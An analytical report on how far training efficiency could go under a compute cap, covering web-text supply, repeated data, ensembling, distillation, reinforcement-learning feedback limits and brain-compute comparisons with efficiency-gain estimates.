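The estimate of 300 trillion tokens comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They started with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, has a median of 510 trillion. They judged 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, good enough for training, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. They then allowed for training on the same text several times, which increases the total up to fivefold. After both adjustments, their estimate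 is 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure already includes repetition, multiplying it by a further factor for repeated training would count repetition twice.

The estimate has held up fairly well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at about 3 percent a year, so two years add little to the total. Mohri and colleagues use a copy of Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, with 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. That is above Epoch's median of 130 trillion for Common Crawl but within its interval, which reached 260 trillion, and the 240 trillion probably includes many duplicate pages.

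The estimate has changed much more because of new methods than because of newly written text. In 2022 the same team estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections of books and papers, and that models could benefit from several passes over the same text. These two findings account for most of the increase to 300 trillion tokens.

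The quantity of text does not limit training at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained on the full stock of 300 trillion tokens with that budget could have only about 560 million parameters. At 10²⁶ FLOP it could have 56 billion, which is small for that budget but not unreasonable. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run would need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to use the full stock.

Particular kinds of text run out much sooner. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content. If Chinese has the same share of usable tokens, it has between 0.7 and 2.7 trillion before any repetition. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's strict threshold, needs 1.8 trillion, so a developer training only on Chinese text could run short. The same is true of any specialist subject with only a few billion tokens.

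### When quality becomes the limit

A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP who trains on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, less than one percent of the usable stock. The developer can therefore be selective and could discard half of DCLM-Baseline, which is itself under 2 percent of the Common Crawl copy. This selectivity is one source of efficiency gains such as the twelvefold improvement from better data that Patel and Han measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Those gains would presumably end once the developer had found the best 1.8 trillion tokens that people have written, because further sorting would not improve the data.

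At 10²⁶ FLOP and 600 tokens per parameter, a run would need 26 passes over the same strictly filtered dataset. A developer would do better to relax the filter. One looser filter keeps 13 percent of Common Crawl, or about 31 trillion tokens, which would take about three passes. Data quality therefore becomes a limit well before quantity does, because a larger run has to accept worse text or more repetition.

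Mohri and colleagues found that the discarded text is worth keeping when there is enough compute. They took random samples of Common Crawl, applied five standard filters, and trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions for many passes. In the smallest sample, about 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. Documents with their words in random order hurt small models but helped large ones, presumably because such documents still show which words tend to occur together.

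The compute needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the size of the collection. With a model of 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text from a standard filter after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over 10 billion. Fifteen times the text therefore took roughly 150 times the compute. For all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP. The projection extends their experiments by many orders of magnitude, but it would have to be too high by a factor of about a million to matter at the strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Filtering general web text should therefore remain worthwhile under a cap. If the compute needed keeps growing with about the square of collection size, the worry that filtering eventually hurts applies mainly to small collections, perhaps up to a few hundred billion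 tokens at this budget.

### Reading the same text again

The easiest way to deal with a shortage of data is to repeat it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for a fixed compute budget, training for up to about four passes over a dataset works roughly as well as training on the same amount of new text. According to the summary of their result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the gains fade quickly after that, and new data helps more.

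*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives the simplest version of the rule. The k-th pass over n tokens is worth n × δᵏ⁻¹ fresh tokens, where δ is a decay factor below 1. If δ is 0.9, four passes are worth 3.4 fresh datasets, ten are worth 6.5 and forty are worth 9.9, and the total stays below 10 however many passes are made. Each pass takes as much compute as training on the same amount of new text, so forty passes use the compute of forty fresh datasets for the value of about ten.

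Real runs can do worse than the formula predicts. Both *Replaying pre-training data* and Kim and colleagues found that loss eventually rises with extra passes because the model starts to memorize its training text, whereas the formula implies that an extra pass never hurts. Muennighoff's team had left most of its overfitted runs out of the fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for memorization to the Chinchilla law. The penalty grows faster than linearly with both the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token, so repeating a dataset is safer for a small model than for a large one.

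*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains that repetition also makes small experiments misleading. Suppose a developer has 50 billion tokens of excellent mathematics and wants them to make up 10 percent of the training mixture. In a test at 10²¹ FLOP, with 20 tokens per parameter, the model reads about 6 billion mathematics tokens without repeating any. In the full run at 10²⁴ FLOP, it reads about 183 billion, or nearly four passes through the set. The test therefore can't measure the effects of repetition, even though the mixture is the same. The developer could shrink the mathematics set in proportion to the test's training tokens, so that the model repeats it as often as in the full run. A compute cap makes the problem easier in one respect, because full runs stay the same size and developers can use each one as a guide to the next.

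The effect of repeating data varies a great deal with the task. On simulated particle collisions, *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) reports that training with repeated data took about ten times the compute to reach the same loss. But for fine-tuning on long worked solutions, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many passes over a small set beat a single pass over a larger one with the same number of updates. A developer therefore needs to test the four-pass rule from pretraining before applying it to later stages.

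### Buying data efficiency with compute

Kim and colleagues studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. With ordinary training, models soon overfitted as the researchers added parameters and passes over the data. The researchers then raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorization, to about 30 times its usual value. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling).

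| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row, but that figure is extrapolated to an infinite number of infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text.

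By Kim and colleagues' rule for setting up ensembles, each of the five models would make 16 passes over the text, for a total of 5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) × 16, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With that compute, the method gets from 200 million tokens what ordinary training gets from 750 million. A developer with plenty of text would instead use the compute to train on about 21 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Kim and colleagues had.

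This recipe suits a developer with spare compute and no more text, but it is a terrible choice for one that has plenty of text but limited compute. If model size grows in step with the data, the recipe would use up 10²⁴ FLOP on only about 17 billion tokens. Under a fixed compute budget, it could help with a scarce language or a specialist subject, but using it on the general web would waste most of the compute.

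Ensembling looks promising for specialist training. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of four averaged 40.4 percent across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team describes its best ensemble as 17.5 times more data-efficient. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier project, and a smaller batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. With better settings, it might well have beaten the ensemble.

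Methods that use less compute give smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hide random input tokens during part of training, and they estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best recipe for repeated data can require so many steps that must run one after another that no number of chips would finish it by a reasonable deadline. All these experiments used small models; the largest in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* had 1.5 billion parameters.

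### Text from other models, and whose compute it uses

A developer can also have a model write new training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Models can clearly produce enough text, but models trained repeatedly on it tend to lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. The best results have come in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check answers and discard the bad ones, which adds information that the model did not have.

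Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output, can help even when nothing checks that output. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of the original data and text the ensemble generated. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained without distillation. More surprisingly, a student also beat a single teacher of its own size, reaching a loss of about 3.43. One theory is that the student in effect averages what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random initialization.

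Whether these gains count as training efficiency depends on how the teacher model's compute is counted. In every row below, a student model with 91 billion parameters trains on 1.8 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher, and the student's own training run takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Teacher | Training the teacher (FLOP) | Writing the text (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One model of the student's size | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
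| An ensemble of eight such models | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| One model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

If the budget covers everything that went into the student, none of these schemes fits within 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if we exclude the teacher's training, generating its text would exceed the budget in the last two rows. But the draft treaty seems to count only the student's training run, which leaves about a hundred times as much compute uncounted in the last row. Developers can also reuse an existing teacher for any number of students. The teacher's compute goes uncounted if it was trained before the cap began, if it belongs to a developer outside the cap, or if the rules treat each member of an ensemble as a separate model.

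An evaluator should therefore ask how a developer produced its data before crediting it with a more efficient method. A student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that matches a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP seems to have a compute-equivalent gain of 100, but if the student learned from that model, a developer without access to the teacher could not repeat the result.

### At most one bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning creates its own data, so it is limited by feedback rather than by the supply of text. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that when the only feedback is pass or fail, the model receives at most one bit of information per attempt, whether the attempt took ten tokens or ten million.

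It often receives less. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90 percent of the time and 0.08 bits at 99 percent. A model therefore learns slowly from tasks that are nearly always too easy or too hard for it, and turning a mostly reliable model into a very reliable one takes many attempts.

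In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides information. Ord puts the amount at up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less. With attempts of a million tokens, a plausible length for tasks that take a person an hour or two, the ratio is 3 million.

Suppose a developer with an 80-billion-parameter model has 2 × 10²³ FLOP left under a cap, a fifth of the strict threshold. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 FLOP per parameter to generate and learn from each token, compared with 6 in pretraining.

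| Use of 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Tokens | Most information available |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | 420 billion | 1.3 trillion bits (160 gigabytes) |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens | 310 billion | 31 million bits (4 megabytes) |
| Attempts of a million tokens | 310 billion | 310,000 bits (39 kilobytes) |

The table exaggerates the advantage of pretraining. Most of the 3 bits per token come from the unpredictability of text, and no learner can turn that into knowledge. For the example model in earlier sections, the reducible loss at the end of training is only 0.14 to 0.23 nats, or 0.2 to 0.33 bits. Counting only that part cuts the ratio about tenfold, but the ratio is still in the thousands.

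Yet reinforcement learning works. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at nearly the same pretraining loss. One reason is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord notes that the exact wording of a hasty forum comment contains many bits that hardly anyone needs. A signal that a proof failed, by contrast, bears directly on the task. A model that already knows a thousand ways to approach a problem needs only about 10 bits to identify the best. On this view, pretraining supplies the strategies and reinforcement learning chooses among them, so 31 million bits could improve a model substantially.

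Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at the tasks it is trained on but improves little else. DeepMind's game-playing programs became far better than people at particular games, yet training on one Atari game usually made a program worse at learning another. If Ord is right, a developer with a fixed compute budget who moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning will get a model with more uneven abilities. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests would overstate its progress in other areas.

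### Richer feedback

A developer can also raise the limit by giving more feedback per attempt. If a checker marks 20 intermediate steps of a 10,000-token solution as right or wrong, the model can receive up to 20 bits instead of one. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Marking intermediate steps also requires a reliable checker, and judging whether the third hour of a research project was well spent is much harder than checking whether a finished program passes its tests.

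A stronger teacher model can also help by giving feedback on every token of a student's attempt. The student then gets a training signal about as dense as in pretraining. As with distilled text, we have to decide whether to count the teacher's compute toward the budget.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Information per attempt sets a bound, but doesn't tell a developer how much its model will improve. For that, researchers fit curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

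R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the plateau, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs. With a starting rate of 0.30 (chosen for illustration), a plateau of 0.61 and a B of 2, the success rate is 0.455 at compute M, 0.548 at twice M, 0.592 at four times M and 0.605 at eight times M. The last doubling adds about one percentage point, which is less than the two-point margin of error the team found for the plateau by repeating a run three times.

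Is A a limit on what reinforcement learning can do? The experiments suggest not, since several choices moved it.

| Change | Effect on the fitted plateau |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for how attempts change the parameters | Rose by a large margin |
| Dropping problems the model already solves 90 percent of the time | Rose |
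| Longer attempts, 32,000 tokens in place of 14,000 | Rose, after a slower start |
| Larger batches | Rose, after a slower start |
| A larger model | Rose substantially |
| Generating attempts continuously, with parameter updates taking effect partway through | Little change, but reached sooner |
| Different ways of rescaling rewards | Little change |

In the first row, two parts of the software computed slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disrupted training. Someone who fitted a curve to the uncorrected runs would have reported a ceiling of 52 percent and blamed the method or the model, but the cause was a rounding error. The effects of the choices also overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed the improvements one at a time from their final recipe, the plateau barely moved and the main effect was slower learning.

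The fits hold the model and the training problems fixed, so extra compute means more passes over the same roughly 52,000 problems. A plateau could therefore reflect a shortage of fresh problems. The success rate also can't exceed 100 percent, so the curve must flatten even if the model keeps getting better at problems harder than those in the test.

Fitted plateaus have the same weakness as fitted loss floors. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually flattens only late, after most developers have run out of compute. Before then, a formula with no plateau, in which the success rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute, fits just as well. Both formulas predicted results reliably at up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also tested their curve mostly at about twice the fitted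 range, including a run extended from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. These tests don't justify using such a curve to estimate a ceiling at ten times the compute.

### Dividing a fixed budget between text and trial

Several of the changes that raise the plateau also use more of the compute budget. A larger model takes more compute for every token, and an attempt of 32,000 tokens takes more than twice as much as one of 14,000. Others, such as the arithmetic fix and the newer formulas, add almost no compute, so a developer with a fixed budget would look for them first. A better starting model can also be worth the extra compute it requires. In Khatri's experiments, the larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, not counting the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

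Reinforcement learning compute has grown quickly in recent years largely because it started from a low base, and developers could not repeat that growth under a compute cap. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer with that split and a fixed total could increase its reinforcement learning at most 28-fold, and only by giving up pretraining altogether. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published charts that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute at run time. At that rate, a 28-fold increase would match the gain from about five times more compute at run time. He also guesses that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning.

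Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. The first point is a fair criticism of the exact ratios. The second is about how far the cost of a given capability can fall, which has little bearing on the most a fixed budget could achieve. Ord's figures also describe particular recipes. If an arithmetic fix can raise a plateau by nine points, a slope taken from OpenAI's early reasoning models can't be universal.

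### The case that data bottlenecks are weaker than they look

In a 2026 article, Forethought argues that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant. The situation under a cap is similar, except that a cap need not limit the compute for experiments. Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data, where coverage means the range of skills the data shows.

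There is a strong case that progress in methods doesn't require more and more text, because better methods achieve the same result with less compute and less data. Forethought adds that developers could not increase their data by orders of magnitude at fixed compute, which the token arithmetic above also implies. Denser rewards would be an exception, but they would provide only a single large gain.

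Data quality is a harder problem. Developers now improve their data by extracting what people already know. They filter the web, pay experts for demonstrations and build practice tasks from real software. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to produce financial models. Once AI systems surpass the experts, they can no longer improve by copying them. Forethought expects progress to continue because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, and because a model can produce better work by thinking for longer. The next model can then learn to match that work without the extra thinking.

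Longer thinking takes compute, though. Suppose an 80-billion-parameter model writes 1.8 trillion tokens of training text and thinks for 100 tokens for each one it keeps. That takes about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 29 times the strict threshold. If the budget included this compute, generating even about 1 percent of the training data this way would use more than a quarter of it. If the rules count only the training run, the developer can generate as much of this text as its other chips allow. Forethought's optimism about quality therefore depends heavily on whether the cap counts the compute used to generate data.

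The need for data coverage creates what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist, so the next model would understand the new method less well than the old one. The system could write the material itself, but that would take more compute. For ordinary jobs, 1,000 people could supply about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months, if their employers agreed.

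Forethought argues that each of these handicaps slows every step of progress by about the same proportion, so progress can still accelerate. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion took. The weak point is the claim that the proportion stays about the same, because checking gets harder as developers move from mathematics and code to tasks whose results take months to appear, and each further gain in quality may need more thinking than the last. However, data in many fields is already close to the level of the best experts, and Forethought notes that if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

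Forethought allows in an aside that methods might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some improvements work only in larger runs, and that this could prevent an intelligence explosion. It classes this as a compute bottleneck, so its conclusion about data doesn't change. Small-scale measurements suggest a similar or larger slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, their annual gains of 1.3- to 1.9-fold are between a quarter and two thirds of the 2.8-fold trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to a period of rising budgets.

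## Comparing machine training with human learning and adding up the room left

A person can become an expert researcher after hearing and reading far less text than any leading language model trains on. If human learning also takes less computation than training a model of similar ability, more efficient methods than today's must be possible, because people already use one. Davidson and Houlden start from this comparison, add up the ways a machine could improve on the brain, and estimate the total room for efficiency gains at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They say their estimates involve a fair amount of guesswork, so the individual terms deserve more attention than the total.

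### The computation in a human lifetime

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any task the brain can. He gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. As checks, he scaled up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex, and calculated an upper bound from the brain's energy supply.

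He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives these totals:

| Brain's computation (FLOP a second) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Compared with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, low end of the plausible range | 10²² | 1 percent |
| 10¹⁵, central estimate | 10²⁴ | Equal |
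| 10¹⁷, high end of the plausible range | 10²⁶ | 100 times as much |
| 10²¹, very unlikely to be too low | 10³⁰ | A million times as much |

The central total happens to equal the draft treaty's strict threshold, and the low total equals its monitored threshold. If the low total is right, a training run too small to be reported to inspectors could use as much computation as a person does while growing up and learning a profession.

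Some people think even the central figure is too high. The essay *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi* narrows the count to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals a second and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about what one gaming graphics card can do, as a very conservative upper bound. Thirty years at that rate is about 10²³ FLOP.

All these figures estimate how much compute would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write. The minimum could be lower, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way. The figures also start from the compute needed to run a brain, and Carlsmith points out that training a system usually takes far more compute than using it. For example, one image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Multiplying by 30 years assumes that the brain learns continuously, using the same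 compute it uses for seeing, moving and thinking.

### Few words, much computation per word

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens. Dividing the brain's estimated 10²⁴ FLOP by that number gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP per word, or 4 × 10¹⁵ if only the first 13 years of brain activity count. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 6 × 10¹² FLOP to learn from each token. Treating a word as one token and using the 10¹⁶ figure, the brain uses around 1,700 times as much compute. Across the plausible range for the brain's compute, the ratio is between 17 and 170,000.

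People may therefore need few examples partly because they put so much computation into each one. A person and a model trained at the strict threshold use about the same total computation, but the person uses it on 100 million words and the model on about 2 trillion tokens. The number of examples also differs widely in Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, while someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would finish about 110,000.

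Machines can also use extra compute to learn more from a small amount of text, as Kim and colleagues' ensembles show. Two contests test how far this can go. The first, BabyLM, began in 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may pass over the text up to ten times and use unlimited FLOP.

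The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The choice of which words to hide changed as training went on. Other strong entries combined masked-word prediction with next-word prediction or used a related method called diffusion. The 2026 edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), extends the contest to more languages.

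BabyLM entrants use very little computation. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 100 million words for ten passes takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the human total. To use 10²⁴ FLOP in ten passes over the same words, a model would need about 130 trillion parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in a brain, partly because the estimate of the brain's computation comes from counting synapses. After the 2024 round, the contest's organisers reported that entries with more training FLOP tended to score higher, which fits the idea that computation can replace data. But nobody has run the contest with anything close to a brain's computation.

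Entrants in the second contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun, get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute and time, and the lowest loss on new text wins. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, March 2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks. An ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in all, reached a loss that a standard model would need a billion tokens to match.

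The ensemble saves data by using much more compute. One pass over the text takes it about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A standard model that follows the Chinchilla rule would have 50 million parameters and need only 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on all of its billion tokens. If each model in the ensemble made 16 passes, as in Kim and colleagues' setup, the tenfold saving in data would take nearly 600 times as much compute as training the standard model.

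The brain appears to learn from roughly ten thousand times fewer words than a model at the strict threshold, while using about the same total computation. If that comparison is even roughly fair, extra computation per word can't fully explain the difference, and the brain must also have a better learning method, better data or a head start.

### Evolution, eyesight and the meaning of a FLOP

Evolution could have supplied the head start. Davidson and Houlden note that the genome limits the brain's learning algorithm to about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. The 80-billion-parameter model used as an example throughout has 160 gigabytes of parameters. Evolution can therefore only have passed on a wiring plan, rules for learning and some instincts, rather than anything like a trained network of that size.

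Yet a genome of 10⁹ bits could hold as much information as all the speech a child hears, although most of the genome has nothing to do with language. At Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, 100 million words contain between 300 and 700 million bits. Evolution may explain a good part of the difference in sample efficiency, but it would not explain how an adult learns tax law or quantum mechanics, which our ancestors never encountered.

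Evolution found those rules through an enormous search. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who used brain estimates to forecast AI progress, estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed around 10⁴¹ FLOP. For a cap on single training runs, one run should be compared with one human lifetime, because evolution's search corresponds to a developer's experiments, which the cap leaves out. Including that search would make the brain look extremely inefficient. The search still matters in practice, because developers might need many experiments to find an algorithm as good as the brain's.

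Children also learn from much more than words. A 2006 study by Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 13 years of waking hours, that comes to nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 80 times the maximum that 2 trillion tokens could carry. But much of this is repetition, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also still learn to speak well. Today's small models don't gain much from pictures either. In BabyLM's 2024 round, no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines.

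Counting what people see as data weakens the claim that they learn from very little of it, but it does not raise the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP, which already covers everything the brain does. If anything, intellectual learning takes less than that total, because much of the brain handles sight and movement.

It is harder to say whether one brain operation is worth one FLOP. Carlsmith declines to call his figure the brain's FLOP "equivalent". A commenter on the hardware essay objects that synaptic signals are very sparse, while graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. A chip that can perform 10¹⁴ FLOP a second may therefore be unable to process 10¹⁴ scattered signals a second.

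Memory is also an obstacle. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. These problems mostly affect the time and hardware a simulation would need. They would raise its FLOP count only if the programmers made the chips process all the zeros.

### Seven ways to beat the brain

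Davidson and Houlden start with an AI system that can fully automate AI research. They assume that it was trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest developer could manage by 2030, and that it performs as well per FLOP as a human expert when running. A person reaches expert level with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the system's training would be 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They widen this to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty about both numbers.

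They then list seven ways in which learning could become more efficient than a person's:

| Source of gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More experience for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
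| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

They judge the top of this range too high and suspect some double counting, so they lower it to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

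The time factor reflects that people study for at most eight hours a day and spend some of that on poetry or history. Better material could include lessons from outstanding teachers and demonstrations by superhuman AI systems. The physical constraints are that signals in the brain travel slowly, that each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, and that the brain can't reuse one set of connection strengths in several places as a transformer does. But computers also have constraints, such as slow access to memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

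For human variation, they estimate that doubling the computation in a person's learning would add about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would correspond to ten times the computation. They argue that a better algorithm is possible because evolution often produces clumsy designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it began. Coordination would improve if AI systems could exchange their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words.

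Forethought's rough note estimates that about 12 orders of magnitude of room are left. It assumes that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which makes human learning 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. It then adds the same 4 to 10 orders for gains beyond human learning and takes the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 15. Davidson and Houlden's midpoint of 11 is close but isn't independent support, because both estimates use the same figures for human learning and the gains beyond it. They differ only in the size of the training run they start from.

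### The undertrained brain and other overlaps

At the top of the range, more experience contributes 5 of the 14 orders of magnitude, and better material and physical constraints contribute another 4.5. The estimate for experience depends on applying the Chinchilla law to a brain. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and one data point per second for 30 years, or 10⁹ in total. By the Chinchilla law, that is far too little data for the brain's size. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that a model that balanced size and data could match the brain's loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

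Hoffmann's version of the published formula provides a check on this. With 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points, it gives a reducible loss of about 1.25 nats, nearly all of it from the shortage of data. The balanced model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has about 255 million parameters and is trained on 8.4 billion data points. Its training takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 47,000 times less than the usual estimate of 6 × 10²³ for the brain.

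But a language model with 255 million parameters is nothing like a human mind. The calculation mainly shows that the Chinchilla law doesn't describe brains. It also concerns the downward limit, whereas Davidson and Houlden intend their total as an upward one.

This factor may also count the brain's advantage twice. Developers already balance model size against training data, and on Davidson and Houlden's figures their models are still 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than an unbalanced brain. Adding another 4.5 orders for balance implies that the brain's algorithm would be more than 8 orders better than a machine's under equal conditions. That is possible, but the brain may instead learn well from limited experience because it has so many synapses. Kim and colleagues found something similar in machines, where larger models kept learning more from the same small body of text when strong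 weight decay limited memorization. If the brain's efficiency does depend on its size, shrinking it and lengthening its education would give up part of the 4-order advantage already counted.

The other terms also overlap. Freedom from physical constraints, the best of human variation and a better algorithm all involve replacing the brain's way of learning with another, so a single new design might achieve all three gains. Spending more time on relevant material is partly the same improvement as using better material. Coordination helps finished models work together but hardly improves what one training run produces.

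A sceptic might count only the largest data term and the largest algorithm term, leaving out coordination and the undertrained brain. That would cut the estimated room for improvement beyond human learning from 4–14 orders of magnitude to 1–4.5. Adding the undertrained brain back would raise it to 2–9.5.

The sum is also a poor guide to the likely spread. If the seven gains were independent, and each were uniformly distributed over its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would lie between about 6.7 and 11.3 orders of magnitude with 90% probability. But the estimates are unlikely to be independent, since someone who is too optimistic about one gain will probably be too optimistic about the others.

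Davidson and Houlden warn that these gains would be much bigger than any seen so far. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for GPT-2's performance fell about 100-fold in three years, and found no example of a much larger drop. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it also concerns a fixed and modest capability, where improvements run out sooner. Some technologies have improved by far more, such as transistors, whose cost fell by roughly 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. But early transistors were very crude, while the brain is already the product of a long search.

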